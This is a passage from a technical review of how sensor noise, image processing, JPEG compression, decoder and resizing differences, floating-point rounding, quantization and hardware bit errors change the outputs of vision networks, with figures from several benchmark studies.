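The slope is about 5.6 at $x=0.01$, 1 near $x=0.24$, and 0.66 at $x=0.5$, so the same amount of raw noise ends up more than eight times as strong in a deep shadow as in a midtone.

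Raw shot noise, however, grows with the square root of the brightness, which almost cancels the curve's falling slope. With shot noise alone, the output noise is only about 20% higher at 0.01 than at 0.5. Read noise has the same standard deviation at every brightness, so the output noise it causes is eight times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5.

For a camera with a read noise of 3 electrons, set so that white corresponds to 10,000 electrons, the rule gives noise of about 1.5 units at $x=0.01$ and 1.2 at $x=0.5$ on a scale of 0 to 255. At a higher ISO setting, where white corresponds to 500 electrons, the noise is about 11 units at $x=0.01$ and 5 at $x=0.5$. In the raw image, the midtone was noisier than the dark tone at both settings.

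The rule assumes that the curve is nearly straight over the range of the noise, which fails in very dark areas. In the high-ISO example, the pixel at 0.01 collects 5 electrons, give or take 3.7. An error of one standard deviation upwards raises the output by about 9 units, while the same error downwards lowers it by about 15. Noise that was symmetric before the curve is now skewed towards black, and its average is too dark. (The formula's slope also becomes infinite at zero. The actual sRGB standard uses a straight line there.)

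If a camera applies several curves in a row, their slopes multiply. A curve changes each pixel separately, so noise that was independent between pixels stays independent.

### Clipping and JPEG compression

The image file can't store values below black or above white, so the camera sets them to the limit. This clipping brightens near-black pixels, as described earlier, and also makes the noise look weaker than it was. For a truly black pixel with symmetric noise, it removes half the errors, so the mean squared error halves and its square root falls by 29%. In SIDD pictures from a Google Pixel phone at ISO 3200, Song and Rodríguez Muñoz estimated that 39% of the noise values in the darkest green areas reached the limit. Anyone who measures noise in deep shadows or blown highlights will underestimate the noise unless they allow for clipping.

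JPEG compression separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at lower resolution, and divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It represents each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a set step size. Finer patterns usually get larger steps because people barely notice those patterns.

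In a flat area, independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 units gives every pattern a random strength with the same standard deviation. If the step for a fine pattern is 10, rounding removes the pattern whenever its strength is below 5, which happens 98.8% of the time. In the other 1.2% of cases, rounding raises the strength to a full step, which leaves a faint ripple across the whole block. Strong compression therefore removes most weak noise, along with weak texture, and turns the rest into patterns that span all 64 pixels. At a quality setting of 97, the default of Bielova and colleagues, the steps are small and most of the noise survives.

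### How correlated the noise is in finished pictures

Song and Rodríguez Muñoz measured the result on SIDD by subtracting its reference images from the noisy ones. After they allowed for brightness, the errors had a correlation of 0.44 between neighbouring pixels and about 0.36 between different colours at the same pixel. The positive sign suggests that shared brightness noise outweighs the negative correlation that colour mixing tends to produce.

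Their report presents a generator of artificial noise that filters random Gaussian values across pixels and colours to give them the right correlation. A lookup table then converts each value into an error with the distribution measured at that pixel's brightness. They scored the output's distribution and correlation separately, using 39 pictures from five phones.

Replacing the lookup table with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance more than doubled the error in the distribution and left the correlation scores essentially unchanged. Removing the filtering between pixels made the error in spatial correlation almost seven times as large and the error in colour correlation almost nine times as large, but slightly improved one of the distribution scores. Artificial noise can therefore have a nearly perfect histogram but the wrong texture, and comparing histograms will not reveal the problem.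 The correlation seems to be short-ranged, since a filter 5 pixels wide did as well as one 25 pixels wide.

The method had lower average errors than three neural noise generators tested on all 39 pictures. Its error was 0.009 for spatial correlation, compared with 0.013–0.019 for the generators, and 0.014 for colour correlation, compared with 0.032–0.047. The comparison favours the method because its filter is fitted to the same kind of statistic that the scores measure. The method cannot reproduce the part of the error that follows edges in the picture, though that part may not be noise. SIDD's references are averages of many exposures and may be slightly blurred, which would leave a difference at every edge.

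### Why averaging removes less noise than expected

Shrinking a picture usually means averaging pixels. Suppose a program replaces a block of $k\times k$ pixels with its mean, and each pixel has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The sum of $k^2$ such errors has variance $k^2\sigma^2$, and dividing by $k^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{k^2\sigma^2}{k^4}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}.$$

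The standard deviation falls to $\sigma/k$. A photograph 3,000 pixels high that shrinks to 256 has $k\approx 12$, so independent noise nearly vanishes.

With correlated noise, every pair of pixels adds a term. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between pixels $i$ and $j$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\sigma^2}{k^4}\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}.$$

With a correlation of 0.44 between direct neighbours and an assumed 0.19 (0.44 squared) between diagonal neighbours, averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels leaves 72% of the noise, compared with 50% if the noise were uncorrelated. If the correlation keeps fading at that rate with distance, averaging blocks of 10 by 10 leaves 23%, compared with 10% for uncorrelated noise.

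Bielova and colleagues saw the practical effect in 3D reconstruction, where a program finds matching points in photographs taken from different positions. They photographed one scene from six viewpoints with a Sony A7R II at ISO settings from 100 to 1600, taking eight shots per setting at each viewpoint. They averaged the eight ISO 100 shots from each viewpoint to get nearly noise-free images. They then added simulated raw noise to the averaged raw images and ran the noisy images through their pipeline. They also added independent Gaussian noise to the averaged JPEGs, with the same variance as the noise in the camera's own JPEGs.

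At higher ISO settings, the reconstruction from the camera's JPEGs had fewer points and rougher surfaces. The simulated pipeline produced a similar decline. Gaussian noise of the same variance hardly degraded the surfaces. One reason is that the reconstruction program halves the size of its input by default, which removes much of the independent noise but less of the correlated noise. The other is that cameras denoise more heavily at high ISO and erase fine texture, whereas adding Gaussian noise to a clean picture leaves the texture intact.

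The experiment does not separate these two causes, and it covers only one scene, one camera and a conventional algorithm without a neural network. But it shows that noise of the correct strength can still make a vision method look much more robust than it is. The same mistake can occur when testing deep classifiers, because their input images are normally shrunk in a similar way.

### Different decoders, different pixels

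A JPEG must be decoded into an array of numbers before the network can use it. The decoder multiplies the stored pattern strengths by their step sizes, adds up the cosine patterns to recover each block, and converts brightness and colour back to red, green and blue. Some libraries take the shortcuts mentioned earlier when adding up the cosine patterns.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, tested decoding and resizing, changing one at a time, with a benchmark called ImageNet-S. It contains ImageNet photographs decoded by three libraries (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and resized in six ways. They stored the processed images as plain arrays so that further compression could not affect them.

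Switching between the three decoders changed the accuracy of 13 pretrained networks by at most 0.04 percentage points. Loading the images with NVIDIA's DALI library raised the accuracy of all 13 by 0.7 to 2 points. This gain is surprising because Wang and colleagues state that the networks were trained on images prepared with Pillow. However, *SysNoise*, by a team that includes Wang, lists the same accuracies for four of the networks, and that team trained with DALI. The most likely explanation is that the 13 networks were also trained with DALI and did best with the library used in training.

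In *SysNoise*, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, loses 0.98 points both on average over the alternative decoders and with the worst of them. The alternatives are therefore practically interchangeable, and the loss comes from switching away from DALI.

In another experiment in the ImageNet-S paper, a ResNet-50 trained on images decoded by Pillow scored 76.4% when tested with Pillow or OpenCV, but 75.3% with FFmpeg. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the 13 pretrained networks, which showed no such drop with FFmpeg.

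### Resizing and colour conversion

Resizing matters more. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest original pixel, bilinear takes a weighted average of the nearest four, and bicubic fits a smooth surface to the nearest sixteen. Libraries also implement the same method differently. When Wang and colleagues shrank an artificial 6-by-6-pixel black-and-white pattern to 3 by 3, nearest-neighbour resizing gave an entirely black picture in Pillow and an entirely white one in OpenCV.

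The 13 pretrained networks' scores varied by about 1 to 2 points across the six methods. The differences were larger for a ResNet-50 trained for the study with Pillow's bilinear method, which scored 76.6% with that method, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method and 72.2% with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method. Most of the drop to 72.2% comes from the mismatch between the training and test methods, since a network trained on nearest-neighbour pictures scored 76.0% on them. That network fell to 74.9% on Pillow's bilinear pictures.

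The two bilinear methods differ because Pillow averages all the pixels that each output pixel replaces, while OpenCV's standard method averages only four, however much the image shrinks. By the averaging rule, Pillow should remove most independent sensor noise in a twelvefold reduction, OpenCV's method should at best halve it, and nearest-neighbour resizing should leave all of it. Neither benchmark measured this, because both used ordinary ImageNet photographs and did not vary the noise.

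Colour conversion is the third source of mismatch. Many hardware decoders output NV12, which stores one brightness value per pixel but only one pair of colour values for every four pixels. With 8-bit values, this takes 12 bits per pixel instead of 24. Converting back to red, green and blue cannot restore the lost colour detail, so the differences appear mostly along edges.

*SysNoise* tests four decoders, 11 resizing methods and one such colour conversion on 26 classifiers, five object detectors and three networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the classifiers lost, with the loss from the worst resizing method in brackets.

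| Network | Original accuracy (%) | Decoder | Resizing, mean (worst) | Colour conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.4 | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.1 | 1.39 | 1.48 (2.43) | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4 | 0.29 | 0.45 (0.93) | 0.17 |
| ViT-Base | 84.6 | 0.61 | 0.43 (0.74) | 0.93 |
| Swin-Base | 83.5 | 0.11 | 0.21 (1.27) | 0.97 |

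The 9.97% loss quoted earlier is for MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, and resizing alone can cause most of it. ResNet-50 loses 3.95 points when all the mismatches are combined, including changes inside the network such as reduced precision. Within a family of networks, the larger ones usually lose less. ViT and Swin, which are transformers rather than convolutional networks, are more sensitive to colour conversion than the other networks.

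The effect of image preparation differs between tasks. Changing the decoder lowered the object detectors' average precision by at most 0.04 points, while the worst resizing method lowered it by between 1.1 and 3.2. For the street scenes, none of the three preparation steps lowered the benchmark's overlap score by more than 0.06 points. A developer therefore cannot use a classifier's drop in accuracy to predict how the same software change will affect a detector.

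### Attempts to make networks less sensitive

*SysNoise* first tested existing defences. Three data augmentation methods, which alter the training pictures to make a network more robust, reduced the losses from decoders but increased those from resizing. A method called TENT, which keeps adjusting a network during use so that its predictions become more certain, made nearly every result worse. ResNet-50's average loss from resizing rose from 0.75 to 4.67 points. *SysNoise* suggests that the mismatches are too small for this kind of adjustment, which then does more harm than the mismatches do.

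The two benchmarks gave conflicting results on adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to make it err. In *SysNoise*, it increased the losses from decoding and resizing. Wang and colleagues had found that it made networks less sensitive to resizing. The accuracy of their ordinary ResNet-50 varied by 5 points across the six resizing methods, and that of one trained against strong perturbations varied by only 1 point. But the stronger training also lowered accuracy from about 76% to 53%. Milder training cut the variation to 2.5 points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

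The simplest remedy, which Wang and colleagues call mix training, was also the most successful. It picks a decoder or resizing method at random during training, so the network sees all of them. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored between 75.8% and 76.4% across the six resizing methods, whereas one trained only on Pillow's bilinear method scored between 72.1% and 76.6%. On Pillow's bilinear method, the mix-trained network scored about 0.4 points lower than the other.

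*SysNoise* reports the same mix-training figures, so the two papers describe one experiment and do not replicate each other. The experiment tested the network only on methods used in its training, so it does not establish whether mix training protects against an unfamiliar library, such as the one built into a new phone.

### Five phones photographing the same pictures

Changing the phone changes the sensor, the ISP and the file format at once. Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and each phone photographed every picture from five angles. One MobileNetV2 network with fixed weights classified all the photographs, and the team checked its answers by hand.

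To find out what caused the 14–17% of unstable results reported earlier, they then varied one step at a time. They tested compression and processing on raw photographs from the iPhone and the Samsung. They could not swap the phones' own ISPs, so they used the desktop programs ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop as stand-ins.

| What varied | Versions compared | Unstable images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole phone | 5 phones | 14–17% |
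| Raw converter, as a stand-in for the ISP | 2 programs | 14.11% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF | 9.66% |
| JPEG quality | 100, 85, 50 | 7.6% |
| Phone running the model on identical files | 5 phones | 0.64% |

Average accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5% across the three JPEG qualities, and was highest by a small margin for the most compressed files. However, the answers for 7.6% of the images changed between right and wrong depending on the JPEG quality.

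The percentages cannot be added together as shares of a total, because an image can be unstable for several reasons and the tests compare different numbers of versions. The 14.11% for the ISP is the least certain figure, because Photoshop and ImageMagick may differ from each other more or less than two phones do. Part of it also reflects the network's lower accuracy, by nearly 5 points, on Photoshop's pictures.

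An experiment by Cidon and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that differences in image processing explain most of the disagreement between phones. They took raw photographs with the iPhone and the Samsung and converted both sets to the same lossless format with the same program. This reduced disagreement by an average of only 11.5% compared with the phones' own JPEGs. If processing and compression were the main causes, most of the disagreement should have disappeared.

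They point out that a phone may already have processed its "raw" file before releasing it, so some of the ISP's influence could remain. Differences in lenses and sensors also remain, along with random noise. The desktop test shows that changing the processing alone can produce this much disagreement, but not that processing causes the disagreement between these particular phones.

Photographing a screen is another limitation. The camera also records the display's grid of pixels, and phones may process that pattern differently from the surface of a real bottle, which could add variation. The controlled lighting instead removes variation that would be present in ordinary use.

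For most unstable photographs, the network's confidence was low whether its answer was right or wrong, which is what small margins would produce. But for a noticeable group of photographs, its confidence was high on one phone's version and low on the other's.

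## Rounding, reduced precision and noisy hardware inside the network

The network multiplies and adds the numbers that make up the picture, and the result depends slightly on the machine. On ordinary digital chips the difference seldom changes a label, as suggested by Cidon and colleagues' five phones, which agreed on identical lossless files. The scores behind identical labels can still differ, and detectors and text generators are more sensitive to such differences than classifiers are. Chips that run at very low voltage or compute with analog quantities make much larger errors.

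### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the leading digits (the mantissa). It can be very large or very small, but it keeps only about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the processor rounds $10^8+1$ back to $10^8$. Therefore

$$(10^8+1)-10^8=0,\qquad (10^8-10^8)+1=1.$$

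Both results follow the rounding rules correctly. In exact arithmetic the grouping of a sum makes no difference, but in floating-point arithmetic it does.

Rounding to the nearest available number changes a value by at most a fixed fraction $u$ of its size:

| Format | Stored mantissa bits | Largest relative rounding error $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 23 | $2^{-24}$, about 0.000006% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 10 | $2^{-11}$, about 0.05% |
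| bfloat16 (BF16) | 7 | $2^{-8}$, about 0.4% |

Bfloat16 also takes 16 bits, but it has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format, which gives it a wide range but coarse steps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, a study of language models, that both 16-bit formats round 1.00012 to exactly 1.

In a sum of $n$ numbers, each addition multiplies its result by $1+\delta$ with $|\delta|\le u$, and no number passes through more than $n-1$ additions. To first order, the computed sum $\hat s$ therefore satisfies

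$$|\hat s-s|\le (n-1)\,u\sum_i |x_i|.$$

A convolution with a 3-by-3 window over 256 channels adds 2,304 products. In 32-bit arithmetic, the bound on the rounding error is 0.014% of the summed magnitudes. The typical error is about 0.0003%, because errors partly cancel and their total grows more like $\sqrt n$. With bfloat16 additions the bound would be about 900%, which is useless, so hardware usually adds the products of 16-bit numbers in 32 bits and rounds the result when storing it. If large positive and negative products nearly cancel, even a small absolute error can be large compared with the remaining sum.

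### Processors, algorithms and batches

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran trained convolutional networks on 75 computing platforms, keeping the weights and inputs fixed. The same picture produced up to 26 different sets of class probabilities. Repeated runs on the same CPU always gave the same output, but on GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same machine.

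On CPUs, outputs differed mainly because the instructions that process several numbers at once vary in width. A 256-bit instruction handles eight 32-bit numbers, so a program can keep eight running totals and combine them at the end. A 512-bit instruction handles sixteen, which groups the additions differently. Schlögl and colleagues found five different outputs among nine generations of Intel and AMD processors with two cores each, and the differences matched the processors' instruction sets. With 16 or more cores, only three outputs remained, because each core had so little work that the widest instructions went unused.

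On GPUs the main cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. The software can compute a convolution directly, rewrite it as a matrix multiplication, or use Winograd's method or the fast Fourier transform, which transform it to need fewer multiplications and round different intermediate values. TensorFlow, the framework in the study, timed each candidate once before the first picture and kept the fastest, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer could change the choice. In 33 runs on one NVIDIA P100, the software used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

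Servers usually process several inputs together, and the batch size can affect rounding. A larger batch changes the shape of the matrices, so the GPU library may divide the sums into blocks of a different size or split one long sum among several groups of processing units. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also attributes differences in results to the chip itself. NVIDIA's matrix units cut off excess digits where standard arithmetic would round to the nearest number, and the details differ between chip generations.

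Sources disagree about whether timing alone can change the order in which numbers are added. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) names thread scheduling as a cause when the software splits a sum. Schlögl and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none once they had accounted for the choice of algorithm. Both may be right, since they concern different software.

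Changing the software can have the same effect as changing the chip. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers that covered three processor designs. With the default software, all four gave identical outputs for 1,000 pictures. Switching one computer to a faster set of routines changed the 32-bit output for all 1,000 pictures but didn't change any labels. The agreement between the four computers is weak evidence about the effect of hardware, because the default software apparently ran the same generic code on all of them.

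### When rounding changes a label

Let the two highest class scores be $s_a>s_b$, with margin $m=s_a-s_b$, and let rounding add errors $e_a$ and $e_b$. The second class overtakes the first only if

$$e_b-e_a>m.$$

If neither error exceeds $E$ in size, a margin above $2E$ guarantees the same label.

Suppose a network gives its top two classes scores of 4.20 and 4.19, a margin of 0.01. In 32-bit arithmetic, an accumulated error of 0.00001 in each score can change the margin by at most 0.00002, or 1/500 of its size. In FP16, numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.004 apart, so the scores round to 4.199 and 4.191 and keep their order. In bfloat16 the spacing is about 0.031, and both scores round to 4.1875. The label then depends on how the software breaks ties, and an error earlier in the network that shifts one score by a single step could put the second class ahead.

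Schlögl and colleagues use a clothing classifier to illustrate how small numerical differences between processors can change the predicted label when two classes are nearly tied. For one picture, two Intel processors gave "shirt" a confidence of 0.98742348 and an AMD processor gave it 0.98742346. For another, the Intel processors chose "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while the AMD processor chose "coat" with 0.49999996.

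Such near-ties are rare among ordinary pictures. Suppose one picture in a hundred has a gap below 0.01 between its two highest confidences, and these gaps are spread evenly. Then only one picture in a million has a gap below 0.000001, and a test set of 50,000 would probably contain none. This fits Schlögl and colleagues' report that labels rarely flip on natural pictures. Under the same assumptions, errors of around 0.01, which bfloat16 can produce, could flip the labels of up to one picture in a hundred.

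The errors can also shrink as they pass through the network. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, the two sets of routines agreed on average to only 2.6 of 23 mantissa bits after the first convolution, but to about 15 bits at the output. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra attribute this to later operations that discard small differences, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

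Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, report much higher rates of disagreement, but for pictures they altered on purpose. They compared each model's answers on one GPU with its answers on several, and searched for small pixel changes that left the single-GPU answer correct but made the multi-GPU answer wrong. The search succeeded for 21–43% of inputs with image-only models and 32–98% with models that also process text. The answers would disagree far less often on unaltered scans. The experiment shows that a small change to a picture can often bring it close enough to a decision boundary for rounding to decide the answer.

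The margin condition also matters for formal guarantees, because a robustness proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail under rounding. For this reason, Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, call for verifiers to model floating-point error, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies certification under floating-point arithmetic.

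### Detectors, captions and generated images

A detector makes many decisions for each picture, and some of them depend on earlier ones. It typically proposes many overlapping boxes and then applies non-maximum suppression, which sorts the boxes by confidence, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

A difference in the seventh digit of a box's score can change how many objects a detector reports. Suppose boxes A and B have almost equal scores, A and C barely overlap, and B overlaps both too much for the software to keep it with either. If A ranks first, the software keeps A, deletes B and later keeps C, so the detector reports two objects. If B ranks first, the software deletes both A and C, so the detector reports one.

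Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, observed such a case. The raw outputs on a CPU and a GPU agreed to within 0.00001, yet the final boxes differed. Sorting by score and then by box position removed the disagreement. This works for exact ties, but if rounding puts one score slightly above another on one machine and slightly below it on the other, the sort will still produce two different orders. Li's study is small and exploratory, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

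Box coordinates are another source of mismatch. *SysNoise* notes that implementations may round them up or down, and that chip makers' closed implementations of box selection often give different results.

A model that writes text about a picture chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each choice as input for the next. One changed token can therefore alter everything after it. If rounding changes the choice with a probability of one in 10,000 at each step, the chance of at least one change in a text of 1,000 tokens is

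$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{1000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

Setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always takes the highest-scoring token, removes deliberate randomness but not rounding. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of vision-language models, describes how the serving software vLLM sizes its memory cache according to the free GPU memory at start-up. The cache size affects which requests vLLM processes together, and so the order of the additions, which changes how the results are rounded.

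The most direct recent measurements in vision come from image generators. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six text-to-image models with the prompt and random seed fixed. Repeating a run exactly always gave a bit-for-bit identical picture, but generating the picture as part of a batch usually gave a different one.

The size of the change depended on the model. The study measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. One diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture, scored between 0.96 and 0.98, although every picture changed. Two autoregressive models, which build a picture from tokens, scored 0.58 and 0.23. Their pictures probably changed more because a small error can make the model pick a different token, while in a diffusion model it can remain a small change. Most of the altered pictures were as good as the originals,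 but some with digits or counters were visibly worse.

Most research on non-reproducible inference concerns language models. Yuan and colleagues ran four of them under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the highest-scoring token. With bfloat16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME'24 mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings, compared with 5.74 for FP16 and zero for FP32. The test has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation with bfloat16 was 1.04 points.

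Where two answers first differed, the most likely tokens often had nearly equal probabilities. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one setting, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

Other experiments show that the effect is irregular. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran a single prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The answer changed only in a batch of eight identical prompts, starting at the 58th token. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the original answer. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) reports that longer answers diverge more but do not become systematically worse. These language-model figures cannot be used to estimate the effect on a vision classifier, which makes one decision per picture and has no later steps to amplify a change in that decision.

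One remedy is to compute with more digits. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32. Another is to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, which some serving software for language models now offers. Conde and colleagues know of no one who has tested such a remedy on text-to-image models. TensorFlow has an option to always use the first available algorithm instead of the fastest, but GPUs that support different algorithms can still give different results.

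Fewer digits can also make outputs agree more often. Schlögl and colleagues found nine different outputs across a set of CPUs in 32-bit arithmetic, four in 64-bit and three in 16-bit. This is consistent with the language-model results, because coarse rounding makes many slightly different values identical but makes the remaining differences larger.

### Eight-bit networks

Quantization replaces a network's floating-point numbers with small integers, which saves memory and energy. If the weights of a layer lie between $-q_{\max}$ and $q_{\max}$, an 8-bit scheme divides each weight $w$ by a step

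$$\Delta=\frac{q_{\max}}{127}$$

and rounds to the nearest integer. The error in a weight is at most $\Delta/2$, or 0.4% of the largest weight. In a sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the rounded weights therefore cause an error of at most $\frac{\Delta}{2}\sum_i|x_i|$. As in a camera's converter, the rounding error has a variance of about $\Delta^2/12$ for each weight. The values passed between layers need a range too, which developers usually set with sample pictures. A later picture that exceeds this range gets clipped, and the bound no longer holds.

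Training can compensate for most of the effect of rounding. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) trained a network with quantized weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When they limited the weights to a narrow range, the network misclassified 4.82% of the test pictures with 8-bit weights and 5.29% with 4-bit weights.

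Quantizing a finished network is simpler but changes more answers. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra compared 8-bit and 32-bit versions on 500 ImageNet pictures. The label changed for 8.0% of the pictures with MobileNetV2 and 6.8% with a version of ResNet-50. These figures measure disagreement rather than lost accuracy, since a changed label may correct a mistake or replace one wrong answer with another. With their small classifier, 2.7% of labels changed. The 32-bit version's average confidence was 0.42 on the pictures whose labels changed, compared with 0.83 overall, as expected from the margin condition.

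An 8-bit network can still be more reproducible than a 32-bit one. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits, so the order of the additions does not affect the result. A product of two signed 8-bit numbers has magnitude at most $2^{14}$, so a 32-bit total can hold about 131,000 of them, far more than the layers in these networks add together. On two ARM processors that apparently used different instructions, the 8-bit versions of both larger networks gave byte-identical outputs for all 500 pictures.

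That result does not hold on every processor. Some Intel-type chips multiply 8-bit numbers and add the products in pairs, storing each sum as a 16-bit value no larger than 32,767. A larger sum, such as $200\times90+210\times90=36{,}900$, is clipped to 32,767, so the final total depends on which products the chip pairs.

A model labelled "8-bit" does not necessarily use integer arithmetic. In the text-to-image study, the software for one autoregressive model used 8 bits only for the weights, and the model's images changed as much with batching as the bfloat16 version's, with an average similarity of 0.60 for both.

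### Bit errors at low voltage

The hardware described so far works exactly as specified. Energy-saving chips sometimes sacrifice this reliability on purpose. A memory's energy use falls roughly with the square of its supply voltage, but below a certain voltage some cells no longer hold their bits reliably. The share of failing cells rises exponentially as the voltage drops further.

Stutz and colleagues model this by flipping each bit of each stored weight independently with probability $p$. The pattern of flipped bits varies randomly between chips but is fixed on any given chip, much like the hot pixels of a sensor. Cells that fail at one voltage also fail at lower ones.

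A bit error can do far more damage than rounding. Flipping bit $j$ of an 8-bit integer, counting from zero, changes the weight by $2^j$ steps, so the highest bit changes it by 128 steps. If zeros and ones are equally common, the mean squared error is

$$p\,\Delta^2\sum_{j=0}^{7}4^j=21{,}845\,p\,\Delta^2.$$

At $p=1\%$ this is about 218 $\Delta^2$, or 2,600 times the rounding variance of $\Delta^2/12$. The two variances are equal when about four bits in a million flip.

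Standard error-correcting memory is not enough at such rates. It corrects only one wrong bit per 64-bit word, and at $p=1\%$, 13.5% of words have two or more.

The choice of integer format can greatly affect robustness to bit flips. On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues tried several 8-bit formats that all had an error of 4.3–4.6% without bit flips. With 0.05% of the bits flipped, the error rose to 86% for a format with one range for the whole network, but only to 5.5% for one with a separate range for each layer. With a single range, the largest weight in the network sets the step size, so flips cause larger changes to the weights in every layer. At a flip rate of 0.5%, rounding to the nearest integer instead of cutting off the fraction reduced the error from 17% to 11.3%.

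They then made the network more tolerant in two ways. The first, weight clipping, keeps all weights within a narrow range during training. The second flips random bits in the weights at each training step, computes the loss with and without the flips, and uses both results to update the intact weights. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures the network misclassified, with weights clipped to at most 0.1 and a training flip rate of 1%.

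| Training | No flips | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, best format | 4.32 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
| 8-bit, with clipping | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
| 8-bit, clipping and random flips | 4.90 | 6.36 | 7.41 | 8.65 |
| 4-bit, with clipping | 5.29 | 7.71 | 10.62 | 15.79 |
| 4-bit, clipping and random flips | 5.39 | 7.04 | 8.34 | 9.77 |

Clipping accounts for most of the improvement, even though shrinking all the weights also shrinks the useful signal and so leaves relative errors the same. Stutz and colleagues argue that training still pushes for high confidence, and that a network with small weights can reach it only by using more of them, so damage to any one weight matters less. They tested this by training with a lower target confidence, 90% for the correct class. As their explanation predicts, this raised the error from 13.1% to 29.4% with a looser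 clipping limit and 1% of bits flipped.

Training on the measured faults of one particular chip generalized badly. A network trained with a fixed pattern of bit flips at a rate of 2.5% had an error of 7.9% on that pattern. When only a subset of the same bits failed, at a rate of 1%, the error rose to 14.1%, because the network had adapted to those particular faults. The error of a clipped version rose to 61.6% with random patterns at 2.5%.

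Training with random bit flips also made networks robust to faults in real memory. Using fault maps measured on two chips, Stutz and colleagues found errors of 7.0% at a flip rate of about 0.9% on one chip and 9.0% at about 1.1% on the other. The second chip's faults ran along columns, which violates the assumption that flips are independent. If a network tolerates a flip rate of 1%, the memory's voltage can be lowered enough to save roughly 30% of its energy.

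An extended version, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), also covers bit flips in the input image and in the values passed between layers, which the same memory holds temporarily. Similar training limited the damage from these flips too. The tests used small images and mostly small networks, so the percentages may not hold for a large detector.

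### Radiation and other faults

A high-energy particle can also flip a bit, by depositing charge in a memory cell or a circuit. Such events are rare and independent, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, like the number of photons in a pixel. If each of $N$ bits flips at a rate $\lambda$, the chance of at least one flip during a time $t$ is

$$1-e^{-\lambda N t}.$$

A flip in an intermediate value affects one picture. A flip in a stored weight affects every picture until the software reloads the weight.

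Here the number format matters even more than at low voltage. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.05 changes it by about 0.000000004, but flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into about $1.7\times10^{37}$. In an 8-bit integer, flipping one bit changes the value by at most 128 steps.

Engineers often imitate such faults by injecting errors into a running chip. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) did this with several networks on an accelerator. With 16 errors per run, about 70% of the results from YOLO, an object detector, deviated from the correct ones, but its mean average precision fell by only 8.95%, so many deviations were too small to matter for detection. In more than 1% of the runs, the system halted and gave no answer, which no training method can prevent. Because the errors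 were injected, these results measure the damage per fault but not how often radiation causes faults.

Simulations often use a simpler model, such as the one in *A Study of Deep Learning Robustness Against Computation Failures* (2017), which gives each element of a layer's output an independent deviation. This is realistic for faulty arithmetic circuits but less so for a convolution with a damaged stored weight, because the network reuses that weight across the whole image, producing correlated errors.

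### Analog and optical computing

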